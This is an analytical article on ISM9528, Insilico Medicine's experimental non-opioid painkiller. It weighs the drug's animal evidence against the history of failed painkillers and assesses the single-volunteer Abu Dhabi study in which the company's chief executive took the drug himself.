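Researchers have standard ways to check whether a drug reduces writhing by impairing movement rather than by relieving pain. In the rotarod test, the animal tries to stay on a turning rod that gradually speeds up, and a sedated or clumsy animal falls off early. Researchers can also put the animal in an empty box and track how far it walks. They then compare the dose that impairs movement with the dose that reduces signs of pain. If a drug halves writhing at 10 mg/kg and animals start falling off the rod only at 100 mg/kg, sedation is a poor explanation for the result. If both happen at 10 mg/kg,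 the writhing test is very weak evidence of pain relief.

A single drug can sedate animals and reduce their reactions to pain at different doses. TRT Haber's *Yeni anestezi adayı farelerde uyutmadan ağrı tepkilerini azalttı*, a Turkish news report, describes an experimental anaesthetic called nidradin. High doses sedated mice, but mice given low doses stayed awake and still reacted less to pain. Researchers who tested only a high dose could not have separated the two effects.

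Researchers can also assess pain by watching what animals do when nobody is prodding them. A Duke University team did this with SBI-810, a non-opioid that acts on a receptor found on sensory nerve cells and in the brain and spinal cord. According to *2025 BluePrint* (2025), a Duke magazine, mice given the drug grimaced and guarded their injuries less. SBI-810 worked better than gabapentin and, in some situations, better than oliceridine, a newer opioid that hospitals use. It did not cause sedation or memory problems, and it kept working after repeated doses. These results are more informative than those Insilico has released for ISM9528, although they also come from mice.

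In the most convincing tests, a successful painkiller makes the animal do more, not less. Mice in pain build poorer nests and run less on a wheel. A drug that relieves the pain should restore both activities, while a sedative would suppress them further. Researchers can also give an injured animal the drug in one chamber and a dummy injection in another, then let it choose between them. If it prefers the chamber where it got the drug, the drug probably made it feel better. But animals also seek out places where they have received addictive drugs, so researchers have to repeat the experiment with uninjured animals. If those show no preference, pain relief is the more likely explanation for the injured animals' choice.

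Insilico Medicine may well have ruled out sedation. Regulators normally want to see how a drug affects animals' behaviour and coordination before they allow it into people, and two authorities in the Emirates approved the first human study. In its November notice, the company reported good results from broad safety screens in cells and animals but did not mention sedation or movement.

### What Insilico has yet to publish

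No scientific paper on ISM9528 seems to have appeared. Satler's account, the interim report and the November notice omit the species, the doses of ISM9528 and morphine, and how and when the animals received the drugs. Foster's article refers only to rodents, so it is unclear whether the team used mice or rats.

The same three accounts give no group sizes or statistical results. They also don't mention blinding, which means keeping the person who scores the animals from knowing which drug each one received. Blinding is especially important in the writhing test because the observer has to decide whether a slight twist counts as a writhe. An observer who knows that an animal got the company's drug may unintentionally leave a few doubtful movements uncounted.

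Insilico has a commercial reason to keep Target Z secret, but it could publish the dose-response curves for ISM9528 and morphine, the number of animals and the rotarod results without revealing the target or the molecule's structure. Outsiders could then at least judge whether the comparison was fair.

Even a complete set of results would not show whether the drug works in people. Satler herself told Foster that animal models "may not translate that well to humans".

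### From chronic pain to acute pain

The emphasis seems to have moved within a few weeks from chronic pain, in Drug Target Review's July headline, to acute pain, in Foster's article. Foster's article is undated but probably comes from around the beginning of August, because it gives Insilico's total as 32 preclinical candidates. ISM9528 was the 31st, in July, and the company had reached 33 by 14 August. Later that month, a table in the interim report listed ISM9528's intended use only as "Pain", but listed another Insilico painkiller for both acute and chronic pain.

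This may be less of a change than it appears, since the magazine could have chosen the word "chronic" itself. If Insilico did change its plans, it had sensible reasons. A drug that starts working quickly suits someone who has just had an operation. Trials in acute pain are also quicker, because researchers can measure relief over a day or two, while a trial in chronic pain usually takes months.

The choice affects which animal results matter. ISM9528 worked better as the dose rose in the spinal nerve ligation test, which is a model of chronic pain. For acute pain, Insilico has to rely on the writhing test, which used a small group of animals, and the surgical test, whose comparison drug is unnamed. Morphine is at least the right comparison for severe acute pain.

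For chronic pain, the comparison would have to run for weeks, with daily doses of each drug. Animals become tolerant to morphine over that time. A non-opioid that kept its effect could relieve less pain than morphine at first and more by the end, so a long test might suit ISM9528 better than the 30-minute test Satler described.

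## How earlier painkillers fared after working in animals

Many painkillers have worked in rodents and then failed in patients, and their history gives a rough idea of how far to trust ISM9528's animal results. Some of these failures cast doubt on the animal tests, while others had more to do with the drug or its side effects.

### Substance P blockers

When something hurts, nerve fibres release a messenger called substance P in the spinal cord. It acts on the NK1 receptor, a protein on the next nerve cells in the pathway, and makes pain-sensing cells more responsive. Drugs that block the receptor therefore looked promising in the 1990s. The review *Possible Anti-Pain Vaccines* says they "reliably reduced pain behaviors" in animals.

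NK1 blockers did poorly in patients after working in animals. *Neuropeptide deficient mice have attenuated nociceptive, vascular, and inflammatory changes* lists unsuccessful trials in shingles pain, diabetic nerve pain, osteoarthritis and migraine. The drugs relieved only pain after surgery. No NK1 blocker on the market is approved as a painkiller, and doctors use them against nausea from chemotherapy.

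Becker, Effraim and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons learned in translating pain knowledge into practice*, partly blame differences between the rodent and human receptors. Those differences led researchers to use higher doses, which may have relieved pain in another way, by keeping calcium out of nerve cells. Substance P also seems to matter less for pain than CGRP, another messenger that pain-sensing nerves release. Experiments on genetically altered mice had suggested that substance P was not essential to several kinds of pain, and Becker and colleagues think this should have worried the drugs' developers.

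### A drug that hit its target and did nothing for pain

The body makes anandamide, a molecule that acts on the same receptors as cannabis and can dampen pain. Pfizer's drug PF-04457845 makes anandamide build up by blocking FAAH, an enzyme that breaks it down. The drug relieved pain in rodents with inflamed paws and in rodents with chemically damaged joints, a model of osteoarthritis, according to *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition*.

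Pfizer then tested the drug in 74 people with osteoarthritis of the knee. Each took a placebo for two weeks and either PF-04457845 or naproxen, a common anti-inflammatory painkiller, for another two, in random order. *An efficient randomised, placebo-controlled clinical trial with the irreversible fatty acid amide* (2012) reports that naproxen lowered pain scores by 1.13 points more than the placebo did, while PF-04457845 lowered them by 0.04 points less. At the favourable end of the margin of error, PF-04457845 had a benefit of 0.63 points, about a third of the 1.8 points that the team expected from standard treatment. Pfizer stopped the trial early.

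Naproxen relieved pain in the trial, so the trial could detect pain relief. PF-04457845 blocked more than 96% of the enzyme's activity, so the dose was high enough. The drug most likely failed because blocking FAAH does little for this kind of pain in people, whatever its effect in rodents.

*Early blockade of joint inflammation with a fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibitor* suggests that the patients were a mixed group and that the drug might still help those whose joint pain comes partly from nerve damage. This explanation looks weak because a different FAAH blocker, ASP8477, later failed in a trial for pain from nerve damage, as *The endocannabinoid system as a putative target* reports.

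### Nav1.7 blockers

Few pain targets have had better evidence than Nav1.7, a channel that lets sodium into pain-sensing nerve cells and helps them fire. People born without a working version feel almost no pain and can't smell, but their nervous systems otherwise seem normal. Some people with an overactive version have attacks of burning pain. Mice without the channel moved normally but did not react to painful touch, heat or chemicals, according to *Chasing the Wrong Door for 30 Years*.

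Pfizer tested its Nav1.7 blocker, PF-05089771, in a four-week trial of 135 people with diabetic nerve pain. Pain fell slightly more on the drug than on a placebo, but the difference could have been due to chance. Pregabalin, an established treatment, clearly beat the placebo in the same trial. In a second trial, of 235 people who had had dental surgery, PF-05089771 did not beat ibuprofen.

The failure may have been due to the molecule rather than the target. More than 99.99% of a drug of this type sticks to proteins in the blood, according to *Recent advances in the pharmacology of voltage-gated ion channels*, so very little is free to act on nerves. Such drugs also hardly enter the spinal cord, where some of the channels are. Genentech's later blocker, GDC-0276, reached the target better, but it harmed the liver and lowered blood pressure in a Phase 1 trial. Insilico designed ISM9528 to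 enter the brain, so it should also reach the spinal cord, but the company does not seem to have reported how much of the drug binds to blood proteins.

### Antibodies that relieved pain and damaged joints

Nerve growth factor is a protein that makes pain-sensing nerves more sensitive, and animal experiments suggested that blocking it would relieve pain. Tanezumab, an antibody that neutralises the protein, did reduce knee pain in a trial of 450 people with osteoarthritis. *Prospects for Therapies in Osteoarthritis* cites a combined analysis of ten trials with 7,665 patients, which also favoured the drug. The benefit was modest, and tanezumab did not consistently beat ordinary anti-inflammatory drugs, according to *Monoclonal Antibodies for Chronic Pain Treatment*.

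But some patients' joints began to collapse. *Current research on pharmacologic and regenerative therapies for osteoarthritis* reports that 16 people needed joint replacements, which led the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to halt the trials. The trials resumed in 2015, and later results confirmed both the pain relief and the risk to joints. Lower doses did less damage but also relieved less pain.

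Becker and colleagues suggest that the joint damage may have occurred because patients overloaded worn joints they no longer felt, or because the joint needs nerve growth factor to maintain its bone and blood supply. Either way, the animal pain tests could not have revealed the problem, because a writhing test lasts half an hour and the damage took months to appear.

### Three drugs dropped in 2025

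Vertex Pharmaceuticals already had an approved non-opioid painkiller, suzetrigine, which blocks a sodium channel called Nav1.8. Its follow-up, VX-993, blocked the same channel. Vertex tested three doses in 367 people after bunion surgery, and none beat the placebo over 48 hours, according to Fierce Biotech's *Vertex drops aspiring Journavx follower in acute pain after phase 2 failure*. The highest dose scored 74.5 for pain relief. Hydrocodone, an opioid, combined with paracetamol scored 94.4, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Vertex’s Selective NaV1.8 Inhibitor Falls Short in Acute Pain Clinical Trial* (2025). A new drug can therefore fail even when an earlier one has shown that blocking the same target relieves pain in people.

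Eli Lilly dropped two painkillers in the same year. In August it dropped mazisotine, which activates a receptor called SSTR4, after trials in osteoarthritis, low back pain and diabetic nerve pain, according to BioSpace's *Lilly Refines Pain Pipeline Again, Scrapping Mid-Stage Program*. The osteoarthritis trial had 202 patients, according to Eli Lilly's *Chronic Pain Master Protocol (CPMP)*. A few months later the company dropped LY3857210, which blocks P2X7, a receptor involved in inflammation, after trials in the same three conditions.

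A Lilly spokesperson said the P2X7 results "did not meet our high internal bar", according to Fierce Biotech's *Eli Lilly sidelines midstage prospect in another pain pipeline pivot*. It is unclear from that statement whether the drug beat a placebo. GSK had already abandoned a P2X7 blocker for chronic pain, and AstraZeneca had abandoned one for rheumatoid arthritis.

Earlier work on the P2X7 receptor is an uncomfortable precedent for ISM9528. *Physiological Roles and Potential Therapeutic Applications of the P2X7 Receptor* reports that an earlier P2X7 blocker, A-438079, worked in three animal models of nerve pain. One was spinal nerve ligation, the test in which ISM9528 probably had its best result.

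### How often new painkillers succeed

*The State of Innovation in Pain and Addiction* (Thomas and Wessel, 2023), a report for the biotechnology industry's trade association, estimated that new pain drugs entering human trials had a 0.7% chance of getting from Phase 1 to FDA approval in 2013–2022, compared with 6.5% for new drugs across all diseases. The report counted only new molecules.

*Estimates of Probabilities of Successful Development of Pain Medications* covers 469 development programmes from 2000 to 2020 and puts the overall success rate for pain drugs at 10.4%. The same method had given 15% for drugs that act on the brain and nervous system. Among pain drugs, those with a high potential for abuse, a group that includes opioids, succeeded 27.8% of the time, compared with 4.7% for those with a low potential.

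| Share that succeeded | New pain drugs, 2006–2015 (Thomas and Wessel) | New pain drugs, 2013–2022 (Thomas and Wessel) | Pain drugs with low abuse potential, 2000–2020 (*Estimates of Probabilities of Successful Development of Pain Medications*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 57% | 40% | 67% |
| Phase 2 | 16% | 14% | 43% |
| Phase 3 | 39% | 21% | 21%, including regulators' review |
| Regulators' review | 56% | 57% | counted in Phase 3 |
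| Phase 1 to approval | 2.0% | 0.7% | 4.7% |

The second analysis uses more generous criteria. It accepts approval in any country, and where the database had no record of a phase that a drug must have passed, it counts that phase as a success. It also seems to include new versions of old drugs. ISM9528 is a new molecule, so the figures from Thomas and Wessel fit it better, but they are based on few drugs. Only 24 had either succeeded or failed in Phase 3, and five of the 19 failures were programmes targeting nerve growth factor.

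Phase 2 is the most informative stage for judging animal results because a painkiller is usually first tested in patients with pain then. Between 57% and 86% of drugs failed at this stage, depending on the analysis and the period. Not all of those failures are evidence against the animal tests, since companies also drop drugs for safety or financial reasons.

Drugs aimed at new targets have done especially badly. In October 2017, companies had 220 pain programmes in human trials or under regulatory review. Five years later, they had suspended 170 and won approval for 21. Seven of the 21 were migraine drugs that block the action of CGRP, and the other 14 acted on long-established targets such as opioid receptors.

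### Why animal results mislead

Rodents can't describe their pain, so researchers often measure a reflex instead, such as pulling a paw away. The spinal cord can produce this reflex without the brain, so a drug can weaken it without changing what the animal feels. The reflex is also a poor measure of the constant ache that brings many patients to a doctor.

The animals are also much more alike than patients are. Laboratory rodents are typically young and closely related, and researchers give them all the same injury a few days or weeks before the test. People with chronic pain are often older, have other illnesses and have been in pain for years. Even patients with the same broad diagnosis can respond differently to a drug. *E‐52862—A selective sigma‐1 receptor antagonist, in peripheral neuropathic pain* reports two trials of one drug for neuropathic pain. On a ten-point scale, the drug beat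 the placebo by 0.9 points in 116 people whose pain followed surgery, but by only 0.1 points in 163 people with diabetic nerve pain.

When patients improve a lot on a placebo, it is hard to show that a useful drug works better, a problem researchers hardly face with rodents. In those trials, the diabetic patients improved by 2.1 points on the placebo, more than the surgical patients improved on the drug (1.6 points).

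Small studies that look successful tend to exaggerate a drug's advantage. In the invented writhing example, groups of six animals gave a margin of error of about 13 writhes. If a new drug's true advantage were five writhes, such a study could produce a clear result only when chance inflated the advantage to 13 or more. Unblinded scoring can inflate it further.

A drug can also succeed in a small human trial and fail in a larger one. Vixotrigine, which blocks Nav1.7 and other sodium channels, met its main goal in a trial of 82 people with pain from a compressed nerve root in the lower back, but failed in a trial of 502 people with the same condition.

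Failed animal experiments are also less likely to be published. If ten laboratories test a drug and only the two with good results publish, readers see only the two successes. One exception is *Fatty Acid Amide Hydrolase (FAAH) Inhibitors Exert Pharmacological Effects* (Hama, Germano and colleagues, 2014), which reported that FAAH blockers did not relieve pain in rats with injured spinal cords, but it appeared after Pfizer's trial had already failed.

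### The case for the animal tests

Morphine, ibuprofen, gabapentin and pregabalin all work in these animal tests, and all help at least some patients. Blocking nerve growth factor also relieved pain in animals and later in patients. Animal studies supported the link between CGRP and migraine too, although that discovery began with blood samples from patients.

A painkiller can fail in people even if the animal tests were right about its pain relief. *Preclinical Neuropathic Pain Assessment; the Importance of Translatability and Bidirectional Research* lists several types of drug that failed because patients could not tolerate high enough doses. One such drug, AMG-517, raised body temperature in healthy volunteers, and its developers stopped testing it before they could find out how well it relieved pain.

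This defence is sound as far as it goes, but the success of established painkillers settles only half of the question. A good animal result is informative only if useful drugs pass the test more often than useless ones do:

odds after passing = odds before × (share of useful drugs that pass ÷ share of useless drugs that pass)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of every 100 candidates would work in patients, and that nine of those 10 pass the animal test, along with 45 of the other 90. Only nine of the 54 that pass, or 17%, are useful. The chance that a drug that passes will work in patients therefore depends on the share of useless drugs that pass as well as the share of useful ones. Morphine and pregabalin are evidence that useful drugs tend to pass, and the substance P and FAAH blockers are evidence that many useless ones do too. Established drugs also had an advantage, since researchers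 adopted some of these tests partly because known painkillers did well in them.

Better methods could help by screening out more of the useless drugs. If only nine of the 90 passed instead of 45, half of the drugs that passed would work. One approach is to test drugs on human cells. Researchers grew nerve cells from patients with a rare inherited disorder that causes burning pain, and PF-05089771 calmed the cells of three patients out of four. When five patients with the disorder took the drug, it reduced heat-triggered pain only in those three. The study was tiny and missed its main goal because the relief came later than planned, but the cell tests predicted who would benefit.

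Human genetic evidence raises a drug's odds of success before any animal test, but success can still be unlikely. Nav1.7 had that evidence, and the drugs that block it still disappointed.

### The odds for ISM9528

A reasonable starting estimate of ISM9528's chance of approval once it enters an ordinary Phase 1 trial is 1% to 5%. Its focus on acute pain may raise that chance a little. Drugs for nociceptive pain, the kind that healthy nerves signal after an injury or operation, succeeded 13.3% of the time, compared with 7.1% for neuropathic pain, though both figures include opioids.

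Outsiders could improve on that estimate if they knew what Target Z was. For instance, they could check whether mice without it still feel pain, a test that might have exposed the weakness of substance P as a target. Insilico may have done this and may have good reason to be more confident. Everyone else has to rely mainly on the general record, which is poor for new targets.

The chance that ISM9528 will prove more effective than morphine in patients is probably even lower. A painkiller can win approval by beating a placebo, and several of the drugs described here failed to do even that.

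## The first human study, with one volunteer

Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's founder and chief executive, took the first human dose of ISM9528 in late October 2026 at the Yas Clinic in Khalifa City, Abu Dhabi. He was the only participant and swallowed three doses over about a week. The study produced useful information about how his body handled the drug, but almost none about whether it relieves pain.

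A brief item on the Chinese financial site 金融界, *英矽智能在阿布扎比完成ISM9528首次人体给药* (2026), describes the study as early Phase 1, open-label and single ascending dose. Open-label means everyone involved, including the volunteer, knows what he is taking. In a single ascending dose study, one group of volunteers normally takes a small dose once, then a different group takes a larger one, but in this study the same man took all three doses.

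### Nine days at the clinic

Geekweek Interia's *Sztuczna inteligencja stworzyła lek przeciwbólowy. Wziął go CEO firmy* (2026), a Polish report of the company's announcement, gives the doses as 25, 45 and 90 mg. The descriptions of the schedule and the pain tests come from Nexithon Technologies, a secondary source, so they are less certain.

By that account, staff first attached electrodes to Zhavoronkov's scalp and ran a set of pain tests. They sent electric current into his ankle in steps, put his hands in ice water and spread capsaicin, the compound that makes chillies hot, across his torso. Then he swallowed the first capsule. He took the three doses on days one, four and seven of the nine-day study. Staff drew his blood 32 times, four or five times a day, until one of his veins collapsed.

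| Day | Dose | Increase on the previous dose | Left over from earlier doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 mg | – | none |
| 4 | 45 mg | 1.8 times | about 0.1 mg |
| 7 | 90 mg | 2 times | about 0.2 mg |

The last column follows from the drug's half-life, the time the body takes to halve the amount of drug in the blood. Insilico put it at about nine hours. The share of a dose that remains is:

share left = (1/2)^(hours since the dose ÷ half-life)

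After three days, or eight half-lives of nine hours each, only 1/256 of a dose remains, about 0.4%. Almost all the drug in the blood samples taken after each dose therefore came from that dose.

But a drug's effect can outlast the drug. Aspirin disappears from the blood within hours, but it permanently disables an enzyme in platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot, and the effect lasts about ten days, until the body has replaced them. Pfizer's failed painkiller PF-04457845 also disabled its target permanently. Insilico presumably knows whether ISM9528 does the same to Target Z. If it does, some of the first dose's effect could have remained when Zhavoronkov took the second.

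### What the blood samples showed

Insilico also reported that Zhavoronkov absorbed the drug quickly and that its concentration in his blood rose in proportion to the dose. According to Nexithon Technologies, the drug's half-life was close to nine hours at all three doses.

These are good properties for a painkiller. Someone in pain wants a pill to start working soon, and a half-life of nine hours, compared with two or three for morphine, makes two pills a day plausible. If a patient took ISM9528 every 12 hours, about 40% of each dose would remain at the time of the next, and the drug would build up over the first few days to about 1.7 times the level that a single dose gives. This is a calculation from single doses, and the study did not test what happens when someone takes the drug every day.

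A drug is hard to dose safely if exposure, the concentration in the blood added up over time, rises faster than the dose. This can happen with alcohol because the liver can remove only so much in an hour, so a person who drinks twice as much can end up with more than twice the exposure. The 90 mg dose of ISM9528 was 3.6 times the 25 mg dose, so proportional exposure would also be 3.6 times as high. The drug showed no sign of a disproportionate rise up to 90 mg.

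The results also suggest that Insilico's animal tests were a fair guide to how a person would absorb the drug. Insilico reported rapid absorption in preclinical work in its November notice, and Zhavoronkov also absorbed the drug rapidly. This is a modest success for the company's chemists and for Chemistry42.

This success is less impressive than it would once have been. Ismail Kola and John Landis, two drug company researchers, estimated in 2004 that poor pharmacokinetics caused about 40% of failures in human trials in 1991, but less than 10% by 2000. Most companies have since learned to filter out molecules that the body absorbs badly or destroys too fast. Nearly all the painkillers that failed in Phase 2 had got past this stage.

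One man's results are also a poor guide to how other people will handle the drug. Codeine, for example, relieves pain mainly because a liver enzyme turns some of it into morphine. Some people have hardly any of the enzyme and get little relief, while others make morphine so fast that ordinary doses have killed some of them. Testing codeine on one healthy 47-year-old man could not have revealed these differences. Age, sex, body weight, food and other medicines can also change a drug's half-life.

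Insilico's first trials of other drugs were large enough to measure this variation. Its trial of ISM8969 has places for 100 people. Its study of ISM5411, a drug for inflammatory bowel disease, enrolled 79 healthy people, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Study Evaluating ISM5411 Administered Orally to Healthy Volunteers*.

The human doses would be easier to interpret alongside the doses that worked in animals. Small animals generally need more drug per kilogram, and a common rule of thumb is to multiply the human dose per kilogram by about 6 for a rat and 12 for a mouse. If Zhavoronkov weighs 70 kg, his largest dose was 1.3 mg/kg, equivalent to roughly 8 mg/kg in a rat or 16 mg/kg in a mouse. If ISM9528 worked at those doses in rodents, his largest dose was in the range where patients might expect relief. If the animals needed 100 mg/kg, it was far below that range, and the clean blood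 results and any lack of side effects would mean much less. Insilico would have to release its animal doses for anyone to tell which is the case.

### Pain tests on a man who knew what he had taken

Researchers often use tests like these to try a drug on healthy volunteers, because they can start and stop the pain when they choose. In the ice water test, they usually measure how long the person can keep a hand in the water, and opioids tend to lengthen that time. With electric current, they look for the level at which it starts to hurt or becomes unbearable. Capsaicin causes burning pain and makes the surrounding skin sensitive to light touch, somewhat as nerve damage does.

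The study's aims, as listed in the November notice, include safety, tolerability, pharmacokinetics and pharmacodynamics, or what a drug does to the body. The company's December release mentions "pain-pathway engagement" within hours of a dose, according to Nexithon Technologies. The phrase suggests that something changed in the scalp recordings or the pain tests after the volunteer took the drug, but it doesn't show what changed, by how much, or whether he felt less pain.

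Even a large change would be hard to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Zhavoronkov kept his hand in the ice water for 60 seconds before the first capsule and 90 seconds after the third. The drug could have caused the improvement, but so could expectation or familiarity with the test, which he had done several times by then. He may also have tried harder, since he founded the company and wanted the drug to work.

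The rising doses make the problem worse. In the nerve injury test on rodents, a steady improvement with dose was good evidence, because a rodent doesn't know which dose it got. But Zhavoronkov knew that each capsule held more than the last. He would have expected a stronger effect each time, and he would also have had more practice at the tests. Either could make the drug appear to work better at higher doses.

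The scalp recordings are harder to influence by willpower. They measure the brain's electrical activity, including its response to a painful stimulus. Some painkillers reduce that response, but so can drowsiness or distraction. A drug that enters the brain and makes people sleepy could therefore look like a painkiller in these recordings, as it could in the animal tests. The recordings also don't show directly that ISM9528 reached its target in his brain. Researchers would normally need a scan with a radioactive tracer that binds to the same target to show that.

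Insilico could have addressed much of this without recruiting anyone else. Zhavoronkov could have had six sessions, three with the drug and three with an identical placebo, in a random order that neither he nor the staff knew. There are 20 ways to arrange three drug days among six, so if the drug had no effect, the chance of his three best results all falling on drug days would have been 1 in 20, or 5%. At three-day intervals, the last session would have been on day 16 instead of day 7. Such a result would have been the first human evidence worth debating, though it would have applied only to one man and to artificial pain.

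The study had no comparison group, so Zhavoronkov's remark likening the drug to a morphine injection can't be based on a fair comparison within the study.

### How much safety one person can show

Nexithon Technologies describes the drug as broadly tolerable at the three doses. The needles caused the collapsed vein. But even if Zhavoronkov had no side effects, the study could show very little about how often other people would have them.

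When nobody in a study comes to harm, the highest rate of harm still compatible with that result, at the usual 95% confidence, is:

highest compatible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ number of people who took the drug)

| People who took the drug, none harmed | Highest compatible rate of harm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

One unharmed volunteer can't rule out a harm rate as high as 95%, because a drug that harmed 19 in 20 people would still leave a single volunteer unharmed one time in 20. Nobody thinks ISM9528 is nearly that dangerous, but that judgment rests on the animal tests and on what Insilico knows about the target, and the human study adds little to it. The volunteer's three doses don't count as three people, because whatever protected him from the first would probably protect him from the others.

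The study made it less likely that 25 mg causes a seizure or a dangerous fall in blood pressure in almost everyone who takes it. If it did, Zhavoronkov would very likely have had such a reaction, and Insilico would have found out before giving the drug to a group. Early human studies are done partly to catch reactions this severe and common.

A study in which one volunteer took three capsules in a week can't show whether ISM9528 causes tolerance, dependence or addiction, or harm that appears as slowly as tanezumab's joint damage.

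### What went wrong in Rennes

In January 2016 a trial of another experimental drug, BIA 10-2474, killed a healthy volunteer in Rennes, France. The drug, from the Portuguese company Bial, blocked the enzyme FAAH, as Pfizer's PF-04457845 does. Like ISM9528, it was taken by mouth and entered the brain, and treating pain was one of its possible uses.

Before the accident, 84 people had taken it without serious harm, either in single doses of up to 100 mg or in daily doses of up to 20 mg for ten days. By the formula above, the rate of serious harm could still have been as high as about 3.5%. Six men then took 50 mg a day, and two took a placebo. On the evening of the fifth day, one of the six fell ill and went to hospital. The next morning, before they knew how serious his condition was, staff gave the other five their sixth dose. The first man died a week after he fell ill, and four of the other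 five developed neurological symptoms, some severe.

The earlier volunteers' good health was evidence only about the doses they had taken. A single dose of 100 mg had done no serious harm, but five daily doses of 50 mg killed a man. This is the part of the story most relevant to ISM9528, because Zhavoronkov took single doses and patients would take the drug repeatedly.

Other FAAH blockers had not caused such injuries, so investigators suspected that the molecule was acting on something besides FAAH. In 2017, Annelot van Esbroeck and colleagues reported in *Science* that BIA 10-2474 blocked several other fat-processing enzymes in human cells, whereas PF-04457845 was much more selective. This supported the suspicion, but the researchers could not prove that blocking those enzymes caused the injuries. They could make the comparison only because the target and the structure were public by then,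 and outsiders can't yet do the same for ISM9528.

The French drug regulator's expert committee also criticised the dosing. Bial had raised the daily dose from 20 mg to 50 mg, after doubling it at each earlier step. Much smaller doses already blocked the enzyme almost completely, so the higher ones added risk with little prospect of benefit. In 2017 the European Medicines Agency revised its guidance on first human trials. The agency asks companies to justify their highest dose, set rules in advance for when to stop, and review the results from one dose before giving the next.

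Companies also commonly use sentinel dosing, in which one person takes a new dose first and the rest of the group waits. This became standard after a 2006 London trial in which six men received an antibody called TGN1412 in quick succession and all suffered organ failure.

By these standards, the Abu Dhabi study's design was cautious in some ways. As the only volunteer, Zhavoronkov was in effect a sentinel, and an unexpected reaction could have injured only him. He had three days between doses, and no dose was more than double the previous one. Whether 90 mg was a sensible ceiling depends on how much of the drug saturates Target Z, which Insilico has not disclosed.

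### How the drug reached a person in four months

In its notice, Insilico Medicine stressed that it had dosed the first human only four months after nominating the drug. It nominated the drug in July and gave the first dose in late October, so the interval may have been slightly shorter than four months.

The 2010 model from Paul and colleagues allows a year for this step, which ends with a drug ready for an ordinary Phase 1 trial. Insilico took about four months, but its work ended with a study of one man.

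The first difference is in manufacturing. Zhavoronkov's three doses totaled 160 mg. A Phase 1 trial that gives repeated doses to dozens of people uses many grams, and the company has to show that each batch matches the last.

Toxicology accounts for most of the difference. In August, Foster reported that Insilico was still assembling its toxicology data. Before an ordinary Phase 1 trial, companies usually dose a rodent and a non-rodent species daily for two to four weeks, then examine the animals' organs. With planning and reporting, this takes several months. Insilico could have finished by late October only if the work was already well advanced in August.

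A smaller package of safety tests is the more likely explanation. American, European and Japanese regulators use an international guideline that allows exploratory studies, in which a few people briefly take a new drug after less animal testing than usual. Before a single human dose in the range expected to treat patients, researchers can give animals of both species one large dose and watch them for two weeks. The company also checks the drug's effects on the heart, breathing and nervous system, and tests whether it damages DNA. The guideline requires even less testing for doses of up to 0.1 mg, but Zhavoronkov's first dose was 250 times that limit.

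An exploratory study would fit what the company has disclosed. Geekweek Interia reported that Insilico completed a full stage of preclinical research on cells, tissues and animals before the first human dose. The work included safety pharmacology, the study of a drug's effects on vital functions. That research could be complete for an exploratory study but not for Phase 1.

Abu Dhabi's health department and the federal drug regulator seem to have given the study only a narrow approval. Nexithon Technologies reports that the registry entry, NCT07932041, lists an expected enrolment of one, and Insilico needs further permission to enlarge the study. So the authorities probably judged that the animal data justified giving a few single doses to one well-informed man. An ordinary Phase 1 trial would have to meet a much higher standard, and the approval is not evidence that the drug works.

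Investors could easily have missed how small the study was. The notice described a trial in healthy adult volunteers and announced the "first" human dose, which both suggest that more people would follow. Zhavoronkov had taken his last capsule by 17 November, if the reported dates are right, but the number of participants became public only in December.

Nexithon Technologies calls the four months "the real story" of the drug. That timeline shows that Insilico and the Emirati regulators can move fast, which is useful to a company whose selling point is speed. But according to the same article, a controlled group of volunteers is expected in 2027, the year Insilico had already given for human trials. The October study may help with choosing doses for that group, but it doesn't seem to have made the 2027 study happen any sooner.

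The study took place outside the FDA's jurisdiction, and Nexithon Technologies leaves open whether the FDA would have allowed the same design. The agency might have allowed something similar, because it has had a route for exploratory studies since 2006, and the small size and limited toxicology testing would not have ruled the study out. The choice of volunteer would probably have raised more questions.

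### The chief executive as volunteer

Genetic Literacy Project's *Biotech companies now using CEOs as human guinea pigs for new drugs* (2016) reported that Zhavoronkov was already routinely trying his company's products on himself, to find out quickly whether laboratory predictions held in a person and whether there were safety problems. The article noted that self-experimentation had become less popular in academic laboratories. According to Nexithon Technologies, Zhavoronkov told Semafor that his friends in pharmaceutical companies would "fall out of their chairs, because it's a big no-no".

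His main argument is speed, and Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner of the FDA, partly agrees. Pitts told The Wall Street Journal that such early testing can help a company drop a failing drug early, before it spends large sums. He also warned that self-experimentation carries safety risks and can't replace the formal trials that a drug needs for approval.

Ruling out a bad drug quickly is a good reason to run a small study early, but this one could have ruled out ISM9528 only for certain faults. Zhavoronkov might have absorbed the drug badly, cleared it within an hour or felt terrible. New painkillers more often fail because they don't relieve patients' pain well enough, and he had no painful illness or injury to treat. Any healthy volunteer's blood samples would have been just as informative, though recruiting a stranger might have taken a few weeks longer.

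The ethical case for Zhavoronkov testing the drug on himself is stronger. Consent means most when the person understands the risks, and he knows the target, the structure and the animal results, which few volunteers could assess even if a company showed them everything. He did not need the fee that draws many people into Phase 1 trials. There is also something decent about taking a risk before asking others to take it. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges drew up in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, gives some support to this idea, since it forbids experiments likely to kill or disable, "except, perhaps" where the experimenting physicians are also subjects. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's later and more influential code, has no such exception.

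But a founder may understand the data and still misjudge the risk, because he has spent years persuading investors that his drugs will work. His position can also put pressure on others. A nurse or doctor at the clinic may find it hard to tell the head of the company paying for the study not to take the next dose, and employees may feel they ought to volunteer after him. The usual protection is an independent doctor with the power to stop the study, which is more important when the volunteer runs the company.

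Bias is the most serious weakness in the evidence. Many side effects, such as nausea, dizziness, low mood or a wish for another dose, are recorded only if the volunteer reports them. Zhavoronkov, the volunteer, has a financial and reputational stake in the drug, which he says lacks morphine's side effects. He may well have reported everything honestly, but people are less likely to notice effects they hope not to find.

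Famous self-experiments mostly avoided this difficulty because their results didn't depend on the experimenter's opinion. In 1929 Werner Forssmann, a German doctor, pushed a thin tube through a vein in his arm to his heart, and an X-ray showed that it was there. In 1984 Barry Marshall, an Australian doctor, swallowed bacteria that he suspected of causing stomach disease, and samples of his stomach lining showed inflammation. A laboratory can also measure Zhavoronkov's blood concentrations whatever he believes, but it can't measure his experience of pain that way.

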